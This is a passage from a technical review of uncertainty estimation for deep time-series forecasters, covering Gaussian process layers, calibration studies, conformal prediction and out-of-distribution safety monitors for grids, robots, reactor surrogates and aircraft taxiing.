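| Miami; five other US cities | 3.45 → 3.47 | 3.00 → 3.11 | 2.99 → 3.09 |

SNGP scored better than the plain network in both the training cities and the new ones. But in three of the four moves to a new city, its score worsened more than the plain network's. Because SNGP already had an advantage in the training city, these results don't show that distance awareness made it more robust to the change.

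SNGP's results with little training data are more troubling, because epistemic uncertainty should help when data are scarce. With all of the Singapore and Boston data, the NLL was 3.47 for the plain network and 3.23 for SNGP. With 3% of the data, about 970 scenes, it was 4.53 for the plain network and 4.61 for SNGP. SNGP still picked the right path more often (13.4% of the time against 10.4%), so its probabilities must have been worse. SNGP may have done worse because Schlauch and colleagues had tuned the length scale and the limit on layer stretch with the full dataset. The informed version reached 3.90 with the same 3%, so a good prior helped much more than the GP layer alone.

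### Influenza before and during COVID-19

Epidemic records contain fewer cases than load or traffic records, and outbreaks differ from one season to the next. The illness dataset in the DeRegiME benchmark shows how strongly the choice of score can affect a comparison on such data. These are the results with the TimeMixer encoder:

| Output stage | NLPD | CRPS | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep kernel, RBF | 1.828 | 0.907 | 3.319 |
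| DeRegiME | 1.952 | 0.888 | 2.949 |
| Student-t head | 2.217 | 0.883 | 2.996 |
| Gaussian head | 3.246 | 0.883 | 3.209 |

The plain deep kernel has the best NLPD and the Gaussian head by far the worst, but on CRPS the deep kernel is the worst and the Gaussian head ties for first. A few outbreak weeks in which the Gaussian head gave narrow predictions far from the observed values would produce this pattern, because NLPD penalizes such errors heavily. The deep kernel apparently avoided these errors, but its forecasts were less accurate overall. NLPD is probably the more relevant metric for a hospital that needs to know how bad next month could get. However, the ranking depends on the encoder. With PatchTST, the deep kernel's NLPD of 2.294 was worse than the Student-t head's 2.150.

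Huang and colleagues trained on US influenza surveillance data from 2009 to 2020 and tested on data from 2021 to 2026, when the pandemic and the measures against it had changed how flu activity developed. Their method, which does not use a GP, freezes a trained forecaster and adds a small correction layer with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. It updates this layer with the outcome after each forecast.

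With a convolutional forecaster and a horizon of 24 steps, the mean absolute error in the pandemic period was 4.54 without the extra Bayesian layer, 4.46 with the layer but no updates, and 1.27 with updates. Moving a forecaster from one electricity transformer to another produced the same pattern, with errors of 2.51, 2.54 and 0.53 respectively. In both tests, a layer fitted only to old data barely changed accuracy, and nearly all of the improvement came from updating it with new outcomes.

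This is consistent with the GP equations, in which the posterior mean can adapt to a changed relation only after the new outcomes enter the training set. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the main tests assume that feedback arrives one step later, while a forecast 24 weeks ahead takes 24 weeks to check in full.

### Calibration of large pre-trained forecasters

A forecasting model can be calibrated without a GP. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many kinds of series and then applied to new ones without further training. They compared these with ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and N-BEATS, a neural network, both trained on the training part of each dataset. The six datasets ranged from heart rates to patent counts.

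The main measure compares predicted and observed frequencies at nine quantiles. If 26% of outcomes fall below the predicted 20% quantile, the error at that quantile is 0.06, and the measure averages these errors. The foundation models' errors were mostly close to 0.05 or lower, while ARIMA and N-BEATS did clearly worse because their intervals were generally too wide. On patent counts, however, every model was badly calibrated and overconfident. On glucose readings, ARIMA scored best on a common substitute for CRPS even though it was not the best-calibrated model, because that score also rewards accuracy.

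Adler and colleagues also trained different output layers on the same frozen networks. Quantile, Student-t and mixture outputs were about equally well calibrated, but Gaussian outputs were consistently underconfident. This matters for GP forecasters because a GP with Gaussian noise produces Gaussian forecasts.

A Gaussian forecast can have the right variance and still be miscalibrated. Suppose the errors follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, and the forecast is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Its 50% and 80% intervals are too wide, containing 61% and 86% of outcomes, while its 99% intervals are too narrow, containing only 98%. Better features or a better kernel would not correct this, because the problem is the assumption that the noise is Gaussian.

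Long rollouts also made the foundation models overconfident, so this calibration problem is not specific to GPs. The effect was strongest when each run of the network covered only a few future steps and so had to feed its own predictions back more often. Sampling complete future trajectories gave better calibration than following one branch per quantile, which needs less computation. Models that forecast the whole period in a single run were generally better calibrated than those using either method.

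Adler and colleagues leave the effect of distribution shift to future work, so their results set a standard for ordinary conditions. Since simple quantile outputs already work well in those conditions, a GP on learned features is worth its extra complexity only if it does better in unusual ones.

### Bayesian encoders and the role of the noise estimate

In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) report interval coverage directly. They trained 17 small encoders on four kinds of signal, including sound and motor torque, and reused them to forecast seven other datasets. Each encoder has a probability distribution over its weights. To keep this distribution small, the method writes each weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices. The spread of the outputs across sampled weights gives the epistemic uncertainty. For each new dataset, they train a new output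 layer to produce the forecast.

The first version of this layer predicted only a mean, so the intervals came from epistemic uncertainty alone. The final version also predicted a standard deviation for the noise. The table shows the average coverage and width of nominal 90% intervals, with widths in standardised units.

| Method | Coverage, epistemic only | Width | Coverage, with noise | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
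| Low-rank Bayesian network | 80.6% | 1.87 | 90.5% | 1.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.8% | 0.36 | 87.8% | 1.65 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 24.6% | 0.28 | 84.6% | 1.52 |
| Plain network | – | – | 82.6% | 1.48 |

With the noise estimate included, even the plain network, which does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, reached 82.6% coverage, so most of the coverage on these records came from the noise estimate. A GP forecaster could likewise have good average coverage with a useless posterior variance if its noise variance was about right.

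The low coverage of dropout and the ensemble in the first version is not necessarily a fault, because an epistemic interval should contain the true function, not the noisy outcomes. In the example with ten training cases at the same point, the posterior variance is 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.1, so a correct model's 90% epistemic intervals would contain only 38% of outcomes. The Bayesian network's 80.6% coverage may mean that its weight uncertainty partly compensated for the missing noise estimate.

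Toure and colleagues also checked how each encoder's uncertainty changed with a dataset's distance from the encoder's training data. They measured distance with eight summary statistics, including the mean, spread and autocorrelation. For an encoder trained on torque signals, uncertainty rose to 19 times its usual level at distance 4 and to 144 times at distance 31. For one trained on sound, it was 3.0 times its usual level at distances 3.7 and 30, and 2.8 times at distance 420. On two other datasets, the sound encoder's uncertainty was lower than on sound.

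Uncertainty over a network's weights has no fixed relation to distance from the training data. A GP's variance levels off far from the data, and it falls below that level only when the features of new cases lie close to those of the training cases. This is an advantage of the GP, though it depends on the features.

The uncertainty estimates, though imperfect, were useful for choosing encoders. Choosing the three encoders with the lowest uncertainty on a new dataset, relative to their own training data, gave average coverage of 89.0%. Choosing by statistical distance gave 82.3%, with slightly wider intervals. The output layer still learned from outcomes in the new dataset, so this tests the reuse of features, not forecasting after a change in the data without new labels.

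Tomar and colleagues show that a simple method can produce competitive probabilistic forecasts. They add random noise to the inputs of an ordinary network and train it with a score that rewards forecasts close to the outcome but also spread out. Their method had the lowest CRPS in about 64% of comparisons on a solar dataset and about 73% on an electricity dataset. The alternatives included Gaussian and quantile outputs and conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors.

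### Coverage during a shift

Most of these studies report one average per dataset, which can hide a severe failure during the event that matters most. The Nasdaq test, for example, has about 1,763 trading days, so a 25-day crash would make up 1.4% of them. If 90% intervals contained 30% of outcomes during the crash and 90% on all other days, overall coverage would still be 89.1%, close to the 90% target.

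Average NLPD is more sensitive to such days, but not sensitive enough to rule this out. A model whose NLPD was 0.1 lower than another's on ordinary days and 5 higher during the crash would still have the better average, by 0.03. DeRegiME's average advantage over the Student-t head was 0.061, so its forecasts in a crisis could have been better, equally good or much worse.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If 80% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in the calm half of a test and 65% in the turbulent half, average coverage is 80%. A model with constant interval width would produce this pattern.

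Experimenters could report coverage by month, or separately for the cases with the highest posterior variance. The second option tests the GP more directly, since its intervals should remain calibrated for unfamiliar inputs, where its variance is high. Both options are limited by the number of independent events in the record. If forecasts are made 24 trading days ahead, nearly all those made during a 25-day crash cover the same fall in prices, so their errors are practically one observation. Estimating coverage in a crisis therefore requires many separate crises, and so many series with different histories.

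## Trials of safety monitors

A safety monitor turns an uncertainty estimate into a decision about whether to act on a forecast. In the fluid-flow program described earlier, it would determine when to run the slow molecular simulation instead of the network. This requires ranking inputs by uncertainty and setting a threshold, not accurate interval widths, so it suits the GP, which is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Whether the monitor helps also depends on how rare those inputs are, how often they lead to harm and how many resources the fallback uses.

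### From a variance to an action

Consider a load forecaster that issues a new forecast every hour, with a GP on its features. A simple monitor works in four steps:

1. The GP computes the posterior variance v(z) for the new window.
2. The monitor compares this variance with a threshold, which the modeller has chosen on held-out familiar windows.
3. It combines the results of successive forecasts, for example by raising an alarm only when three in a row exceed the threshold.
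4. An alarm leads to a response. The program may warn the operator, add a safety margin (a car might slow down) or switch to a slower method that people trust.

The score should leave out the noise variance, so that a merely noisy evening doesn't look like an unfamiliar one.

Training windows are unsuitable for setting the threshold because each one lowers the variance at its own position. Suppose the modeller has 199 held-out windows and uses the 190th smallest variance as the threshold. If a new window is as familiar as the held-out ones, its variance is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 10/200, or 5%. That 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, and the long-run false-alarm rate for one particular set could easily be from 2% to 8%. The calculation also assumes that the windows are independent, but overlapping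 weeks are not.

A threshold chosen this way controls only false alarms. The number of unfamiliar windows it catches depends on future conditions, which nobody can measure in advance.

At one forecast per hour, a 5% false alarm rate means 1.2 false alarms a day. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 11 months if successive results were independent. But overlapping windows have similar variances, so false alarms come in runs. Applying the whole rule to long held-out stretches and counting the alarms gives a safer estimate. The rule also delays every correct alarm by two hours.

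The alarm threshold and timing also have to suit the fallback. If an engineer can check two forecasts a day, the threshold has to keep alarms to about two a day, whatever the variances are. A car that hands control to its driver must do so early enough for the driver to react.

### Tracing an alarm to past cases

A GP can also help to explain an alarm, because its forecast is a weighted sum of training outcomes. With the weights w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹c, the earlier formulas become

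m(z) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

v(z) = k(z, z) − Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ

Suppose two training days lie at feature positions 0 and 1, with the usual settings (signal variance 1, length scale 1 and noise variance 0.1).

| Position of new day | Weight on day at 0 | Weight on day at 1 | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The forecast for the day at 0.5 draws almost equally on both past days. The day at 3 has small weights on both, so its forecast is mostly the prior mean. An operator who sees the past days with the largest weights can tell that the record contains nothing similar to the day at 3.

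The list of the most heavily weighted days may be even more useful when no alarm sounds. In the heatwave example, the network gave a day at 40 °C the same features as mild days, and the variance stayed low. The list would consist of mild days, and an engineer would see the mistake at once. But someone has to look at the list, and the weights do not show which input made a day unusual.

Approximate GPs make it a little harder to explain a forecast by the weights on its training cases. With inducing points, the weights apply to representative locations that may not match real days. SNGP's random waves still allow weights on training cases. For regression, the weight of case i is φ(z)ᵀP⁻¹φ(zᵢ)/σ². None of the trials below tested such explanations on operators.

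### Rare events make most alarms false

Suppose that 1% of windows are unfamiliar, and that a monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. This monitor is an excellent detector, with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 if the scores of both groups are Gaussian with equal spread.

Out of 10,000 forecasts, 100 have unfamiliar inputs, and 90 of these raise an alarm. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, if p is the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

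share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

For half the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.9%. ROC-AUC does not depend on p, so two systems with the same ROC-AUC can differ widely in the share of their alarms that are right.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. Here, an alarm raises the probability that an input is unfamiliar from 1% to 15%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.1%. The fallback is used 6.5 times for each correct alarm, which is worthwhile if the fallback is a second forecast that takes a minute, but unacceptable if it is an emergency stop on a motorway.

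Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to bad forecasts. If the network forecasts well on half of the flagged unfamiliar windows, only about 8% of alarms identify a bad forecast on an unfamiliar input.

### Three risk bands from an SNGP

Xue and colleagues use SNGP's variance to sort predictions into three bands. They choose the lower threshold with Youden's index, which for any candidate threshold is

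J = share of wrong predictions above it − share of right predictions above it

The threshold with the highest J on familiar validation data separates low from medium uncertainty. The upper threshold is the largest variance in those data. A user may accept a low-uncertainty prediction if a mistake would be tolerable. When the stakes are high, as in a cancer diagnosis, the user passes other predictions to a human.

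Using the maximum uncertainty among validation cases as the alarm threshold gives few false alarms. With n comparable validation cases, the next familiar case exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1). But a single strange validation case can raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses most unfamiliar inputs.

In the main trial, a classifier predicts diabetes from US health data. Xue and colleagues trained it on white non-Hispanic people and tested it on other groups. Since only one of the 21 features had really shifted, they also added random noise to enlarge the difference. They used heart attack data with some artificial features for the unfamiliar cases. The table shows average variances.

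| | Ordinary cases | Shifted cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP accuracy | 87.4% | 82.9% | – |
| SNGP variance | 0.0085 | 0.0407 | 0.0598 |
| Deep ensemble variance | 0.0007 | 0.0046 | 0.0032 |
| Monte Carlo dropout variance | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

SNGP was the only method whose variance rose at each stage. Its thresholds were 0.010 and 0.034, so the average shifted case fell in the highest band. Yet the model classified 82.9% of shifted cases correctly, only 4.5 points below its accuracy on ordinary cases. If all high-variance cases went to a doctor, the doctor could therefore end up reviewing many correct predictions. The case study doesn't report how many mistakes this would have caught.

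Xue and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between SNGP's variance and an input's distance from the training data in latent space. This is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are good, because the GP computes its variance from positions in that space.

A second trial, on rotated and displaced handwritten digits, suggests that a GP layer works best when combined with other methods. Under shift, the calibration error (ECE) was 0.162 for a single SNGP, 0.110 for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks and 0.044 for an ensemble of ten SNGPs. The SNGP ensemble loses the advantage of a single run, but it accounts for both distance from the data and disagreement between training runs.

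### A walking robot

Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, tested a GP monitor on a real four-legged robot walking in a circle 3 metres across. The GP predicts the robot's next position and heading from the current ones and the commanded speeds. It works on these five numbers directly, without a deep network's features. The predicted function is a weighted sum of 1,500 waves:

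f(z) = Σⱼ βⱼ cos(ωⱼᵀz + φⱼ), with Gaussian weights βⱼ

The frequencies ωⱼ and phases φⱼ determine the kernel. The method can fit them to a simulator or a physical model of the robot, so the kernel contains prior knowledge of how the robot moves. For this trial, the team instead fitted them to ten minutes of data from the robot walking on flat ground.

At each step, the monitor draws 20 functions from the posterior and uses each to simulate the robot's path over the next three seconds. The score is essentially the average squared gap between these paths and the one the robot took, divided by the noise variance. Because each simulated path uses a single function throughout, its errors can build up over time, as they should.

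The team disturbed the robot by pulling on its body with a rope, covering part of the path with rocks, or poking it with a pole. The table gives the percentage of time steps that each model flagged.

| Kernel | Undisturbed walking | Rope | Rocks | Poking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the robot's motion | 1.8% | 66.7% | 64.4% | 79.0% |
| Standard (Matérn) | 87% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 97.3% |

The standard kernel predicted even ordinary walking badly, so it was useless here. With the fitted kernel, the monitor clearly distinguished disturbed from undisturbed runs. The figures for the disturbed runs are not detection rates, because the rope was slack for part of the circle and the rocks covered only a section, so even a perfect monitor would have flagged fewer than 100% of steps.

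This score can respond to concept shift, which a GP's posterior variance cannot detect. For example, a taut rope changes where a command takes the robot, even if the robot's position and the command are both similar to the training data. The monitor detects the change by using the observed motion, but this takes up to three seconds, which may be too long if the robot is about to fall.

Marco and colleagues set the threshold after the trial, by rescaling the scores from all environments to run from 0 to 1 and flagging those above 0.5. This would not work in practice, because the threshold depended on the disturbed runs it was meant to detect. Flagging 1.8% of time steps also amounts to about 11 per minute of ordinary walking. The robot did not act on the alarms, and the team left that to future work.

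GPs can also monitor what a network represents. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) fits a GP to a trained network's internal activations for a few labelled examples of a concept. The probe distinguishes a fuzzy concept from one with too few examples. In one test, it estimated a 57% chance that an olive was a fruit, with high certainty in the estimate, and a 91% chance that it was a "blicket", an invented category, with low certainty. On images, it detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as established methods. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies GPs to large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Both papers are about measuring uncertainty, and neither tests a monitor with a fallback.

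### A reactor forecaster with a slower fallback

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, tested a monitor that sends doubtful cases to a slower method. Their network imitates MAAP, a program that simulates severe accidents in nuclear power plants. They trained it on simulations of one type of accident, the loss of a reactor's component cooling water. The network forecasts ten quantities, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels, in 15-minute steps over a 72-hour accident, using its own predictions as inputs.

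The monitor has no GP. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state x lies from the average training state μ, taking into account how the variables usually vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training states. Suppose two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is 1.03. If one is above average and the other below by the same amount, the distance is 4.47, because the two rarely move in opposite directions.

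The score is the average distance of the predicted states over the whole rollout. Jeong and colleagues count a forecast as a failure if its R² is below zero, meaning its squared error is larger than that of always predicting each variable's average. Forecasts failed in 3.2% of 1,100 test scenarios, and the score ranked these failures above the other forecasts with an ROC-AUC of 0.895.

The threshold was the 40th percentile of the scores in half of the scenarios, and the monitor was tested on the other 550. With the main version of the network, it accepted 202 forecasts and sent 348 scenarios to MAAP, including all 18 failures. Choosing 348 scenarios at random would have had less than a one in 4,000 chance of including every failure. In three other training runs, the monitor accepted an average of 36.8% of forecasts, and none of those were failures.

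This caution led to many unnecessary full simulations, as only 18 of the 348 (5%) were needed by the R² criterion. The team did not measure how much time the combined system would save.

The monitor looked almost perfect under another definition of failure, but it was much weaker on the temperature at the core's exit, the quantity that matters most in an accident. A forecast fails this check if its peak temperature is wrong by more than 100 kelvin, if it misses or invents a crossing of a critical temperature, or if it mistimes a crossing by more than an hour. Across the four training runs, an average of 8.8% of accepted forecasts failed. Without the monitor, the main network failed in 21.3% of scenarios. The monitor's ROC-AUC for these failures was 0.579, close to chance.

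The main result is optimistic for two further reasons. The team chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same scenarios, and they acknowledge that stricter evidence would require new ones. The network also received the times when pumps and other safety systems switched on or off, which came from MAAP's own records. In an earlier version of the network, holding these inputs at their initial values reduced the median R² from 0.90 to −4.68. A user who wants to avoid running MAAP would need another source for the automatic switching times.

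A GP might rank the failures better than the Mahalanobis distance, which treats the training data as a single cloud. In the earlier example with winter days at 0 and summer days at 10, a spring day at 5 is at the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but a GP would give it a high variance. Jeong and colleagues found some support for a local measure. In a check that used the true course of each accident, distance to the nearest training states had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the forecast error, compared with 0.70 for the Mahalanobis distance. They did not test a GP, and no distance measure can detect a wrong forecast that stays close to familiar states.

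### Forecasting safety instead of unfamiliarity

An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, illustrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting motions were very unlikely under the training distribution, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have raised an alarm, but the controller still kept the pole upright.

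They propose to forecast the safety margin directly. For the cart, safety means that the pole leans less than 12 degrees and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. The margin is

ρ = minimum over the 20 steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|)

If the pole's largest predicted angle is 9 degrees and the cart's largest predicted distance is 2.0 units, the margin is min(3, 0.4) = 0.4. A negative margin means a violation.

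*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) applies the same idea to simulated aircraft taxiing. A network steers the aircraft by camera, and a separate forecaster predicts quantiles of how far the aircraft will stray from the centreline over the next three seconds. The monitor raises an alarm if a chosen quantile exceeds 5 metres, so choosing a higher quantile makes it more cautious. Heading error has a similar limit. The table shows results for the best forecaster, with precision and recall calculated for violations of the limits, not for unfamiliar inputs.

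| Quantile | Centreline, precision | Centreline, recall | Heading, precision | Heading, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.804 | 0.618 |
| 0.95 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.515 | 0.815 |
| 0.995 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.308 | 0.932 |

At its most cautious setting, the monitor predicted nearly every centreline violation, and 92% of its alarms were correct. It predicted 93% of heading violations, but only 31% of those alarms were correct. Much of this difference arises because heading violations were rarer. The published counts imply nearly 50,000 time steps with a centreline violation and only about 2,300 with a heading violation. Forecasting safety directly therefore does not remove the base-rate problem, in which most alarms for a rare event can be false.

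A GP could supply the quantiles. Its 99.5% quantile is the mean plus 2.58 standard deviations, so it would exceed the limit either when the mean gets close to the limit or when an unfamiliar input makes the forecast uncertain enough. An unfamiliar input would not raise an alarm if the mean was far enough below the limit. Sharifi and colleagues used other kinds of probabilistic forecaster, so using a GP this way remains untested.

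A third group of monitors predicts safety from the latent states of a world model, a network that compresses camera images into latent vectors and forecasts future vectors. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses a second network, the evaluator, to classify the forecast scene as safe or unsafe. The paper tests this monitor on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart with a pole, and a small physical car that drives by camera.

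The evaluator is less accurate on forecast images because they differ from the real images in its training data. On strongly distorted forecasts for the racing car, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 99.6% to 63.9%. The share of unsafe scenes that it judged safe rose from 0.4% to 52.8%. Using latent vectors instead of images reduced that share to 30.8%, and adapting the evaluator to the forecast images without labels reduced it to 7.1%. For the physical car, the F1 score fell only from 96.2% to 93.0%.

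World models also make it possible to look further ahead, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that a network that predicts safety in one step did better at long horizons than a two-stage model that first forecasts the scene. The 2025 version, which uses newer architectures, reports the opposite. At the longest horizon in its main comparison, the best two-stage model did better than the best one-step model for the racing car (79.0% against 75.1%) and tied with it on the other two systems.

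These evaluators work on the kind of representation one would attach a GP to. High posterior variance could indicate that a forecast latent state is unlike the evaluator's training data. Mao and colleagues did not try this.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects a forecaster's intervals using its errors on held-out data. It works with any forecaster, and for a GP one natural procedure is as follows:

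1. For each of n held-out cases, divide the absolute error by the predicted standard deviation: rᵢ = |yᵢ − m(zᵢ)| / √(v(zᵢ) + σ²).
2. Choose the permitted miss rate δ, such as 10%, and let q be the kth smallest of these values, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.
3. For a new case, issue the interval m(z) ± q√(v(z) + σ²).

With 99 held-out cases and δ = 10%, q is the 90th smallest value. If the GP's Gaussian intervals were right, q would be close to 1.645. Suppose q is instead 2.4, which means the intervals were too narrow. The 90% interval in the one-case example then widens from ±0.72 to ±1.05 at distance 0, and from ±1.71 to ±2.50 at distance 2. The held-out errors set the overall scale of the intervals, but the GP still determines where they are wide.

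The guarantee is

P(outcome lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − δ

Conformal prediction requires the held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. The new case's score, r, is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, even if the features and the kernel are wrong. But exchangeability fails if the distribution shifts between the held-out data and the new case, and successive loads are not exchangeable even in a stable year.

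The conformal guarantee also holds only on average. As in the market-crash example, the intervals can fail on the days for which the operator wanted a GP. Dividing the errors by the predicted standard deviation helps if the variance rises on those days, but conformal prediction will not correct a variance that stays low because of feature collapse.

Mao and colleagues apply the idea to probabilities of safety. They group held-out predictions, compare the average predicted probability in each group with the share of cases that were safe, and derive a bound on the gap. For the racing car, the average bound was 0.09, so a predicted 80% chance of staying on the track would become a range of 71% to 89%. The bounds held for 96% to 99% of test groups, against a target of 95%. The bounds apply to group averages under unchanged conditions, not to a single drive.

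### Adjusting intervals after each outcome

Adaptive conformal prediction gives up exchangeability and learns from errors as they arrive. It replaces the fixed miss rate δ with a working level δₜ and updates it after every outcome:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller δₜ gives a wider interval, and the interval is infinite when δₜ is zero or negative.

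With δ = 10% and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the working level by 0.018 and each hit raises it by 0.002. If demand collapses when the level is 0.10, five misses in a row would lower it to 0.01 and a sixth would take it below zero, so the next interval would include every possible value. Nine hits offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues quote the exact guarantee, which Gibbs and Candès proved in 2021. For any sequence of outcomes, after T forecasts,

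|observed miss rate − δ| ≤ (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

In the example, with δ₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 46/T. After 100 forecasts, this guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 56%. After 1,000, the miss rate must lie between 5.4% and 14.6%, and after 10,000 it must be within half a percentage point of 10%.

The result needs no assumption about the data, so it holds under covariate shift, concept shift or both. However, it guarantees only average coverage over time, which a method can achieve by alternating between intervals that are too narrow and infinite ones. The misses may still occur in the first hours of an emergency. The update also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, which is not the case for hourly forecasts made a day ahead.

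The same construction works with a GP if the ratios rᵢ come from recent forecasts instead of a fixed held-out set. After a lockdown, the common factor q would grow and widen every day's interval, while the posterior variance would still make some wider than others.

For safety monitoring, Lin, Dutta and colleagues put an adaptive interval around the predicted margin. If the predicted margin is 0.4 and the interval extends 0.5 to each side, its lower end is −0.1, so an alarm is appropriate even though the forecast itself is safe. Using the interval catches more violations but adds false alarms, so the researchers also update the forecaster with new data to keep its errors small and the intervals narrow. In tests on predicting collisions of small racing cars and race cars, the adaptive intervals met their guarantee where other methods did not, and the updates recovered part of the lost precision.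 The trials assumed perfect knowledge of the map, the car's state and the obstacles.

### Scoring inputs or correcting outputs

The main advantage of a GP score is that it is available before the outcome. On the first day of an unprecedented heatwave, there are no errors yet for adjusting adaptive intervals, but a GP score can flag the forecast for an engineer to review if the learned features reflect the temperature. This early warning matters most where one bad forecast can do serious damage or where outcomes arrive late. With the reactor network, the user can get the true answer only by running the simulation they hoped to avoid.

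Correcting outputs directly uses the model's actual errors, so it responds to concept shift and does not depend on what the network has learned to treat as similar. It can also be very simple, like the quantile correction by Yao and colleagues. For a grid operator who gets every outcome within a day and mainly needs reliable interval widths, it makes sense to start with this kind of correction and add a GP only if it improves coverage on unfamiliar days.

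Monitoring both the errors and the variance also helps to diagnose a problem. If errors grow while the variance stays low, either the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the features have collapsed. Changing the variance threshold would then do little good, and the forecaster needs new outcomes or better features. If the variance is high but errors stay small, the new conditions are probably harmless, and adding them to the training set will stop the alarms.

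None of these studies compares a GP score with adaptive correction on the same deep forecaster, and none reports data from a monitor in regular use. The reactor, taxiing and lane-keeping results come from simulators, and the physical trials involved one robot in a room and small model cars. Such tests can't show how operators react after months of mostly false alarms. They are also too small to establish very low failure rates. With no failures among 202 accepted reactor forecasts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one accepted forecast in 10,000 fails would require about 30,000 accepted forecasts with no failures.
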